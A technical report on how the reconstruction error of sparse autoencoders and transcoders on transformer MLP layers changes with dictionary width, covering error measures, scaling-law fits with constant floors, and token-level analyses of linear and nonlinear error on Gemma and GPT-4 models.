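# Reconstruction failures of sparse autoencoders and transcoders on transformer MLPs, and whether wider dictionaries remove them

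## Sparse dictionaries on MLPs and how their errors are measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into a few learned parts. A transcoder does the same for one step of the model's computation. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior through its internal computations. Each approximates a long vector of numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. The sum never matches the vector exactly, and the difference, called the reconstruction error, is small on most inputs and large on some. This error affects every explanation that researchers build from the dictionary. The obvious remedy is a wider dictionary, meaning one with more directions, and this report examines whether it works.

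### MLP layers and their neurons

A transformer language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as

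x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier parts of the transformer.

In its simplest form, an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get one neuron's activation, and multiplies the activations by a second matrix. Each neuron therefore has an input direction, which determines how strongly it activates, and an output direction, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to that activation. Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input directions, gate and up, and its activation is σ(gate · x) × (up · x). Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a strongly active gated neuron responds to roughly one direction, which is up + gate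 when its activation is positive and up − gate when it is negative, so they count each gated neuron as two units.

The nonlinear function makes the layer useful but also hard to trace. Without it, the two matrices would combine into one matrix, and a researcher could follow any direction through the layer by multiplying by that matrix.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that activates on city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Elhage and colleagues proposed the standard explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property that the model represents or computes with. The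 feature directions then have to overlap, and they cannot all line up with neurons. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each present independently with probability p, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means f₁ is present, and a negative h means f₂ is. This reading fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, just as when both are absent. At p = 0.01, that happens on one input in ten thousand. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Recovering features from superposition therefore requires a nonlinear readout and an assumption of sparsity, and sparse dictionaries rely on both.

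Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features sit at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions do not overlap. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over from their toy networks to real ones, but were much less certain that the geometry they had found would too. Individual neurons are also sometimes interpretable. In layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of single neurons were about as coherent as those of transcoder latents. The neurons were less coherent than the latents when the samples came from their whole range of activation.

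### Encoder, decoder and the sparsity rule

An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Its output z is far longer than x and has one entry per latent, the learned unit of the dictionary. Most entries are zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one direction per active latent, scaled by that latent's activation. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc) and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec), much as a neuron has an input and an output direction.

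Training minimises a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

where S penalises activity and λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. Early SAEs used the ReLU function for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sum of the activations for S. That penalty has a side effect. It falls when activations get smaller as well as when fewer latents are active, so training shrinks the activations below their proper size and adds error even where the dictionary has the right directions.

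Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the encoder's k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and k controls sparsity directly. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every token, however complicated the activation, which matters when some tokens are much harder to reconstruct than others.

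*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ, leaves values above θ unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Suppose a latent's raw value is 3 when its feature is present and 0.4 when it is absent. Plain ReLU lets the false 0.4 through. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the 3 to 2.5. JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 removes the 0.4 and keeps the 3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly. This number jumps as a threshold moves, so it has no useful gradient for training, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly. They estimate the gradient of that average from the raw values close to the threshold. With 131,000 latents, their SAEs reconstructed the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity, and results on MLP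 outputs were similar.

### Changing the target: transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes what the layer produced. It leaves open how the layer produced it. Dunefsky and colleagues changed the target to get at the computation. Their transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but x is now the input to the MLP and the loss compares the result with the MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

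*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats sparse autoencoders and transcoders as one optimisation problem with different inputs and targets. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends this description to cross-layer transcoders, whose latents help reconstruct the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own.

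Circuit analysts want this change because they try to build a graph that shows which features cause which others and, finally, the model's output. Suppose one SAE latent before an MLP responds to Polish surnames and another after it responds to something the analyst wants to explain. An intervention on one prompt may show that the first latent contributed to the second, but Dunefsky and colleagues note that this reveals little about how the two are connected on other prompts. English surnames might activate the later latent equally well on another prompt, and on a third the Polish surname might have no effect on it. The effect passes through many nonlinear neurons, so its size changes with the input.

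A transcoder replaces that tangle with a direct path. The contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later transcoder, along the residual stream, is

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i and e_j the encoder direction of latent j. Only z_i depends on the prompt. The product in brackets comes from the weights, so an analyst can compute it once for all prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues tried the method on a known behaviour of GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. When they kept only the most variable units of MLP 10 and fewer than 24 of them, transcoder latents preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. The 24th latent then caused a sharp drop, apparently because it raised the probability of every year alike.

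The formula is exact for the transcoder but describes the model only as well as the transcoder approximates the MLP. Shi and colleagues stress that nobody has derived a bound on how much the approximation error affects the contributions. The formula also assumes that latent j is active and takes the attention patterns as given. Dunefsky and colleagues themselves warn that the error may contain key information.

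### Three sites, three problems

Researchers fit these dictionaries in three ways. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs everything the model has accumulated for a token up to that depth. An SAE on the MLP output reconstructs what one MLP layer adds to the residual stream. A transcoder predicts that same output from the MLP layer's input.

The last two share a target but pose different problems. According to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an SAE receives its target as input and only has to find a sparse code for it, while a transcoder has to approximate a nonlinear map between two spaces. The same paper tested both on an MLP built so that every output is a sum of a few vectors from a known set of 8,192. SAEs of exactly that width recovered the true vectors poorly, with an average best-match cosine similarity between 0.365 and 0.469, where 1 would be a perfect match. Transcoders recovered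 them better, even though their task is harder.

Studies of trained language models disagree on whether transcoders or MLP-output SAEs disturb the model less. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and found that at equal sparsity transcoders disturbed the model no more than SAEs did, and sometimes less. Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release of SAEs and transcoders. They suggested several possible explanations, including that transcoders work less well on larger models or gated MLPs, that JumpReLU helps SAEs more, and that one of the two implementations contains an error. Dunefsky and colleagues had also tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. The disagreement is unresolved, and it is a good reason not to assume that results from one site or model hold for another. Much of the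 evidence on width comes from SAEs on the residual stream, so claims about MLP transcoders need separate evidence.

### Measures of size and error

Width is the number of latents in the dictionary, including dead latents, which never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and that 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE with them. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and in a TopK dictionary it equals k. Comparisons across widths mean little unless L0 stays the same, because a dictionary allowed to use more latents per token will usually reconstruct better at any width.

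The commonest measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With y for the target, ŷ for the dictionary's output and ȳ for the average target over the dataset,

FVU = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect dictionary scores 0, one that always outputs the average scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1. The denominator differs between sites, so an FVU of 0.2 on an MLP output is not the same amount of error as 0.2 on the residual stream.

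FVU weights all variance equally, regardless of how the model uses it, so researchers also measure how much the reconstruction raises the model's loss. They replace the true activation with the reconstruction during a forward pass and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. Some convert the result into a percentage of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss with the activation set to zero. Gao and colleagues consider this scale too generous, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. Their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4's residual stream recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had a loss corresponding to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

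The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so a gain on one token can offset harm on another. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole prediction. If p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and q the distribution after the replacement, then

KL = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it cannot be negative on any token.

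FVU and KL can rank the same two methods in opposite order. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B. The pruned layers had an FVU above 1, worse than a constant guess. After they trained one linear map to correct each pruned output, KL fell below that of transcoders, but FVU stayed substantially higher. They concluded that part of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. Faithful predictions therefore don't require a low FVU, and a low FVU alone is weak evidence of them.

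Circuit studies need the error vector itself as well as its size. For a given prompt, they compute y − ŷ at each layer and token and place it in the graph as an error node alongside the latents. Adding the error back to the reconstruction restores the true activation, so the graph reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt, however poor the dictionary is. Error nodes have no interpretation, so any influence on the output that runs through them is unexplained, even if the latents are readable.

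### What an average can hide

Suppose ten tokens have activations that each lie at a squared distance of 100 from the mean, for a total variance of 1,000. A dictionary leaves a squared error of 10 on nine of them and 90 on the tenth. The total error is 180, so FVU is 0.18. A dictionary that left an error of 18 on every token would have the same score. In the uneven case, the tenth token accounts for half the total error, and the dictionary fails to explain 90% of that token's variance. A circuit traced through that token would run mostly through an error node.

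If a wider dictionary halves the error on the nine easy tokens but doesn't change the error on the tenth, the total falls to 135 and FVU to 0.135. A chart of error against width would show the error falling by a quarter, but not that the tenth token's share of it has risen from a half to two thirds.

A falling FVU is therefore a weaker result than it looks. It may also never reach zero, since published fits of error against width include a constant term. Even zero error would not settle what the circuit is. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each point in the space, and would reveal no structure.

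Let ŷ_n(x) be the output of a dictionary of width n on input x, with L0 fixed as n varies. There are two questions about what happens as n grows. Does the error ‖y(x) − ŷ_n(x)‖ go to zero for every input x, not only on average? And does the circuit built from the dictionary come to contain the features the model uses, with the same connections as in the model?

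## How average error changes with width: sweeps on GPT-4 and Gemma 2

A sweep by Gao and colleagues suggests that the average error of an SAE falls steadily as the dictionary widens but does not reach zero. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They also trained them on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself, using a layer five sixths of the way through each network. Before training, they scaled every activation vector to the same length so that tokens with longer vectors did not count for more. They measured the error as FVU.

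"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" compares widths in two ways. The first finds the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, and the second trains each width until its error stops falling. The paper calls the first comparison "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because researchers want the latents rather than the reconstructions, and a wider dictionary reaches low error more easily. Training to convergence shows the best reconstruction the method can reach at each width.

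The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The researchers lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so they excluded it from the converged series. Their scaling law for width was therefore fitted to much smaller dictionaries, with roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand latents and k between 32 and 512.

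### The law and its constant term

For n latents, k of them active on each token, the fitted error on GPT-4 is

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. Written as powers, this is

L(n, k) ≈ 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^−(0.017 + 0.042 log k) + 0.27 × k^−0.085

The first term shrinks faster with dictionary width when k is larger. Each doubling of width reduces it by about 11% at k = 32 and about 18% at k = 512. At any width above about 500, more active latents make this term smaller despite the factor k^0.26, because a larger k also makes the exponent of n more negative.

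The second term does not contain n. It is what remains when the width goes to infinity, and it depends only weakly on k. These values follow from the formula:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| infinite | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

At k = 32 the two terms are equal at about 240,000 latents, and beyond that width the constant makes up most of the predicted error. Shrinking the first term to a tenth of the constant would take more than 300 billion latents. Raising the number of active latents, k, sixteenfold lowers the constant only from 0.20 to 0.16. There is also a limit to how far k can usefully rise, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the activations. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, many latents at k = 512 were active on a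 large share of tokens.

With a constant of 0.20, a fifth of the variance stays outside the dictionary at every width, and circuits built from the dictionary keep their error nodes. If the error followed a pure power law, enough compute could train a dictionary wide enough to reach any target error. At k = 32, the larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same error as the smaller ones, and their error fell more slowly with width.

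### Noise as an explanation

Gao and colleagues added a constant because their curves fitted substantially worse without it. They had not expected to need one, since an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct anything. They hypothesize that activations contain a range of components, some with much less structure than others, and that the least structured may be close to random noise. A sparse dictionary is efficient because it reuses directions that recur across many tokens. Noise has no such directions, so a dictionary can reconstruct it better only by covering the space more finely. With one active latent per token, halving the distance between an activation and its reconstruction in d dimensions takes on the order of 2^d times as many latents.

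To see how noise behaves in a width sweep, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions. The error fell as n^−0.04, where n is the dictionary width. On GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions, it fell roughly as n^−0.26. Halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as wide at the GPT-2 rate, but about 34 million times as wide at the noise rate. Over a tenfold range of widths, the error on noise falls by only 9%, so a curve fit can easily include it in the constant term. On this account, the "irreducible" error does shrink with width, but too slowly for wider dictionaries to help in practice.

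The experiment shows that noise could produce the bend, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Information spread densely over many directions might produce the same bend, and the model might use that information. An analyst studying circuits can ignore noise but not a dense computation. One way to look for structure in the error is to split it into the part that a linear map can predict from the activation and the part that it can't.

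### Rival explanations of the floor

Nobody has observed the constant directly. It is the value that a chosen formula approaches far beyond the widths in the fit, and Gao and colleagues' own results show how uncertain that value is. Their fit for the compute-limited comparison is

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

where C is the computing spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining. With unlimited computing, a researcher could train every width to convergence, so at the same k this constant should match the one in the joint law. But the joint law gives between 0.16 and 0.20 over the tested values of k, and would come down to 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000. One of the two extrapolations, or both, must be well off.

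Undertraining can also make error seem to level off at a floor, because wider dictionaries that stop training too early have errors that are too high. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. By that rule, 16 million latents need more than 35 times as many tokens as 65,536 latents, but each latent gets fewer tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that the rule must eventually break, because the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero. Their converged series guards against undertraining within its range, but it can't show what happens far outside it.

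Dead latents have a similar effect, because they count towards the width without reducing the error. Suppose the error falls as n^−0.16 in the number of live latents, and that all latents are alive at a width of 16,384 but only a tenth are at 1,048,576. The nominal width grows 64 times but the live width only 6.4 times, so the error falls by 26% instead of 49%. A plot of error against nominal width would level off even though the error still followed the same power law in live latents. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents are unlikely to explain Gao and colleagues' own constant, however, because only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE. At the same exponent, that raises the shrinking term by about 1%.

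Some of the error comes from the encoder. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for activation values that gave a better reconstruction. The error fell noticeably for both TopK and ReLU, so the encoder had not made the best use of the directions already in the dictionary. Widening the dictionary would not necessarily correct that. The constant in the fit may therefore combine noise, dense structure, encoder error and the effects of extrapolation, and the fit alone cannot separate them.

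### Gemma 2 and the MLP sites

The law describes the residual stream. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 small, where the error peaked around layer 6, but they used those runs to compare sites, not to derive a law for width. *Gemma Scope* covers many more MLP layers, but it also varies width mainly on the residual stream. Its width suite has JumpReLU SAEs after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with the number of latents doubling from 16,384 up to 524,288. At a given L0, the wider SAEs reconstructed better.

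The narrowest SAEs in this suite trained on 4 billion tokens and all the others on 8 billion, so tokens per latent fell from about 244,000 at a width of 32,768 to about 15,000 at 524,288. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, that sixteenfold widening would require six times as many tokens. The rule may not apply to JumpReLU SAEs on another model, but any flattening of the error at the largest widths could result from short training as well as from a limit of the dictionary.

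*Gemma Scope* has MLP-output dictionaries of two widths for each model, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 16,384 and 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B. FVU was roughly comparable for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction consistently raised the model's loss the most. This is probably because one MLP layer usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so a large relative error in its output is a small error in the stream. A small rise in loss after replacing one MLP's output is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has captured what the layer does.

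The transcoders in *Gemma Scope* exist only for Gemma 2 2B at a width of 16,384, so they can't show how width affects transcoder error. They raised the loss more than the MLP-output SAEs did, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues had found, and *Gemma Scope* lists differences in training among the possible reasons. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and no method for preventing dead latents, so conditions differed considerably between the two comparisons.

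In *Gemma Scope*, each SAE's encoder starts as a copy of its decoder, so each latent at first detects the same direction that it writes. The Google DeepMind team did not initialize the transcoders this way, because a transcoder reads from one space and writes to another. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this initialization was one of the two main remedies for dead latents, and it substantially lowered the error. If more transcoder latents died without it, the transcoders were in effect narrower than the SAEs they were compared with. This is a conjecture, and *Gemma Scope* does not list it among its explanations.

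### Width sweeps of 2025 and 2026

Very few studies vary width on MLP transcoders while holding L0 fixed. Many released suites don't allow the comparison because they have a single width. For example, the Qwen-3 transcoders that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses for circuit analysis all have 163,840 latents. L0 can also vary within one width. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picked one *Gemma Scope* transcoder per layer by hand, and their average L0 ranged from 70 to 115 over the first eleven layers.

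*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor suite that Google DeepMind (2025) released for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025. The suite includes much of what a transcoder sweep needs. In each of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, four layers have transcoders with about 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 latents, trained towards L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Each comes with and without a skip connection, an extra matrix from input to output that handles the linear part of the layer's computation. McDougall and colleagues report that the skip connection lowers the transcoders' FVU at a given L0. Their comparison of widths uses residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, where wider dictionaries reconstructed better without becoming noticeably harder to interpret.

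Anyone who runs the transcoder sweep on these weights will have to measure L0 instead of relying on the targets. *Gemma Scope 2* controls sparsity with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the target, so the penalty is very weak near the target. When *Cross-Layer TopK* used the same kind of penalty with a target of 360, L0 stalled at 452.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, at target L0 values of 80 and 160. SAEs of both widths explained a substantial share of the variance in MLP outputs. On attention outputs, the wider SAEs recovered the model's performance less reliably and explained unusually little variance at layer 2. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary splits stable features into less consistent fragments and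 is harder to optimise.

Only the second suggestion can account for worse reconstruction. A wider dictionary can copy a narrower one and leave its extra latents unused, so the lowest error it can reach at a given L0 is never higher. If it does worse, training has failed to find a solution as good as the narrower dictionary's. The learning rate may be one cause, since He and colleagues used the same rate at both widths. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate that still converges scales as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so it halves when the dictionary is four times wider. A layer where the wider dictionary does no better is therefore only weak evidence that more width can't reduce the error.

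*Cross-Layer TopK* trained cross-layer transcoders on the MLPs of Qwen3-8B at widths from 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer, with L0 fixed at exactly 360 active latents per token in total over 36 layers. In an earlier sweep by Ameisen and colleagues, who used JumpReLU, L0 changed along with the width. With L0 fixed, FVU scaled as the width to the power −0.16, falling about 11% per doubling and reaching 27.1% at the widest setting. Every transcoder was trained on the same 3.2 billion tokens, a budget chosen because the error had levelled off by then. The evaluation excluded tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text.

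In the same study, at 32,768 latents per layer, JumpReLU left 41.2% of latents dead and had an FVU of 32.2%, while TopK left 3.2% dead and had an FVU of 27.1%. JumpReLU did worse even though it used more active latents per token. By the study's law for width, losing as many latents as JumpReLU did would raise TopK's FVU from 27.1% to about 29%, so dead latents account for less than half of the gap between the two methods.

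*Cross-Layer TopK* doesn't establish whether cross-layer transcoders have an error floor, because it covers only a fourfold range of widths. Its fitted law has no constant term, so the predicted error falls to zero at infinite width. The law gives an FVU of 33.8%, 30.2% and 27.1% at 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents. A curve with a floor of 10% and a steeper exponent of −0.24 passes through the two end values and misses the middle one by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even at a million latents per layer, the original law would give about 15.5% and the curve with a floor about 17.4%. Training cost kept the study from testing wider dictionaries.

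## Tokens that every width reconstructs badly: Gemma 2 9B

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) compared dictionaries token by token and found that wider ones mostly still fail on the tokens that narrower ones reconstruct badly. On Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with about a million latents made their largest errors on much the same tokens as SAEs with 16,384.

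They call the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter", and studied it in 329 existing SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama SAEs have only one L0 and two widths per layer, so the results on width come from the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, mainly those at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model.

Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, and dropped the first 200 positions of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and measured R², the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for, on the other 97,000. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

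### Predicting the size of the error

Write the error as e(x) = x − x̂. One regression predicts its squared length from the activation:

‖e(x)‖² ≈ a · x + b

The vector a and the number b are the same for every token, so the prediction depends only on how far x extends along a single direction. Across widths, L0 values, layers and models, it still accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in error size, and for 86% to 95% at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It was less accurate in the first few and last few layers.

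For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues tried to predict error size from the token's identity, the number of active latents, the model's loss and the length of the activation vector. Each predicted error size much less well than the full activation did, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. Long activation vectors and text that the model predicts poorly therefore don't fully explain the large errors.

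Activation length matters much more in some other SAEs. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) divided tokens into four groups by activation length and found that reconstruction failed in the group with the longest activations. There, an independently trained SAE had a fraction of variance explained of −136, meaning its squared error was 137 times the variance. Latents that responded only to length used up most of the sparsity budget on these tokens. Part of the difference may be because Engels and colleagues excluded the start of each passage, where extremely long activations are common.

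When an SAE's error consists of missing features, the squared error can be a linear function of the activation x. Suppose the missing features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and feature i has strength sᵢ whenever it is present. Each feature that is present then adds sᵢ² to the squared error. If a is the sum of the missing directions, each multiplied by its strength, then a · x also rises by sᵢ² whenever feature i is present, so it predicts the squared error exactly. In a real model, directions overlap and strengths vary, so the prediction is only approximate. Engels and colleagues take its high accuracy as a sign that much of the error consists of features the SAE has not yet learned.

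### Predicting the error vector

A harder regression predicts the whole error vector:

e(x) ≈ Bx + c

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, activations have 3,584 dimensions, so B is a matrix of almost 13 million numbers. The average R² over the dimensions ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs and fell as either width or L0 rose.

An SAE's target is also its input, so a linear map can recover a missing feature. Even if the dictionary has no latent for a direction, that direction is still present in x, and B can read it out. The recovery is clean only if the missing features are orthogonal to the learned ones. They can't all be orthogonal here, because even the narrowest dictionary has more than four times as many latents as the space has dimensions.

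The linear map did more than correct for shrinkage. The *Gemma Scope* reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the true activations, and a linear map could correct that by adding back a fraction of x. If it had done only that, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

They use this regression to define the two parts of the error:

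LinearError(x) = Bx + c

NonlinearError(x) = e(x) − LinearError(x)

For example, suppose a feature takes the strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. A dictionary with no latent for the feature leaves an error of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which a linear map predicts perfectly. If the dictionary instead has a latent with the right direction but a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5, it reconstructs strengths 2 and 3 exactly and misses strength 1, so the error is 0, 1, 0 and 0. The best straight line through those points accounts for only about 7% of the variance, so almost all of this error is nonlinear.

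The names describe only what the regression can predict, not what causes the error. If an SAE drops random noise from an activation, the noise is still in x, so a linear map can recover some of it. Linear error may therefore include the noise that Gao and colleagues suggested could explain their constant term. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that predictable error has structure, but that this structure need not consist of interpretable features.

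To measure the nonlinear part, Engels and colleagues add the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction and compute the variance still unexplained:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx + c)

In a least-squares fit, the remainder is uncorrelated with the prediction, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole error.

### Comparing the same tokens across widths

The evidence that wide and narrow SAEs fail on the same tokens comes from a regression with a single multiplier, r, and a constant, d:

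‖e_wide(x)‖² ≈ r × ‖e_narrow(x)‖² + d

This regression's only input for each token is the narrow SAE's error, not the activation, and it applies the same r and d to every token. It can succeed only if the wide SAE's errors rise and fall with the narrow SAE's.

Suppose a narrow SAE has squared errors of 10, 20, 30 and 80 on four tokens. If a wider SAE has errors of 7, 14, 21 and 56, multiplying the narrow SAE's errors by 0.7 predicts them exactly, so R² is 1, and the fourth token still has by far the largest error. But if the wider SAE has learned what the fourth token contains, its errors might be 7, 14, 21 and 10. The best linear fit then has an R² of about 0.005, because a large error in the narrow SAE no longer implies a large one in the wider SAE.

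Engels and colleagues took SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 close to 60 and widths from 16,384 to about a million latents, and fitted this regression to every pair of widths. R² was high for every pair, though lower for pairs whose widths differed more. The real SAEs therefore behaved much more like the 0.7 case than like the one with the repaired token.

A wider dictionary can substantially reduce the error on every token and still give a high R², because errors that all fall by the same proportion remain perfectly predictable. A high R² does rule out a wider dictionary that mainly improves the worst tokens. If the same holds in the dictionaries used for circuits, a prompt with large error nodes at one width will probably have relatively large ones at a greater width too. A researcher could then use a narrow dictionary, which takes less compute, to find the prompts on which a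 wider one is likely to do badly.

A different dictionary might still reconstruct these tokens well. The SAEs all come from one suite, with the same design and similar training data, so they may share the same weaknesses. Every SAE up to a million latents could reconstruct a token from a rare subject badly, while one with a hundred million reconstructs it well. Separating the linear error from the nonlinear error gives some indication of how much wider dictionaries could help.

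### The part of the error that stays flat

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues took the SAE at each width whose L0 was closest to 60 and fitted the total error as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the width. Nonlinear error changed so little with width that they fitted it with a constant, 0.122. Subtracting it from the total gives the linear error:

| Width | Total FVU | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
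|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| infinite | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Making the dictionary 64 times wider removes almost half the linear error but only 29% of the total error, so the nonlinear share rises from 39% to 56%. Halving the distance to the fitted floor of 0.186 takes about nine times the width, so each further gain requires far more latents than the last.

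The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. In a sample of 100, the linear error shrank as the SAEs widened, while the nonlinear error stayed mostly constant. This helps explain why the same tokens remain hard to reconstruct. A token with a large nonlinear error at 16,384 latents still has it at a million, where it makes up a larger share of the total error because the linear error has shrunk. Engels and colleagues checked this by adding the size of the narrow SAE's nonlinear error to the regression across widths. The unexplained variance fell by up to 5%, which supports the explanation, though the gain is small.

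They propose that the error has three sources:

e(x) = missing features + dense component + introduced error

Missing features are those the dictionary has no latent for. The dense component is whatever in the activation isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. Introduced error arises when the dictionary has learned a feature but its direction is slightly off or its strength is wrong, as with the JumpReLU threshold above. Adding latents directly reduces only the missing features. If linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and nonlinear error mostly of introduced error, then linear error should shrink with width while nonlinear error stays roughly level.

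Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Engels and colleagues tested this account on artificial activations. They used the outputs of a 16,384-latent SAE as the activations, so they knew every feature in them. They masked some latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The regression method recovered both kinds of noise well, with estimates that had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of dense noise and 0.90 with the amount of introduced error.

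The method failed on a different artificial dataset, in which each activation was a sum of random directions drawn from a set of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions. Even without added noise, the linear map couldn't recover all of the missing part, and it did worst when an intermediate share of the directions was missing. Nonlinear error can therefore appear even when the dictionary has introduced no error. Engels and colleagues consider random directions a poor imitation of a language model's features, as do other researchers who have studied how models respond to perturbed activations. Even so, the failure makes nonlinear error an uncertain measure of introduced error.

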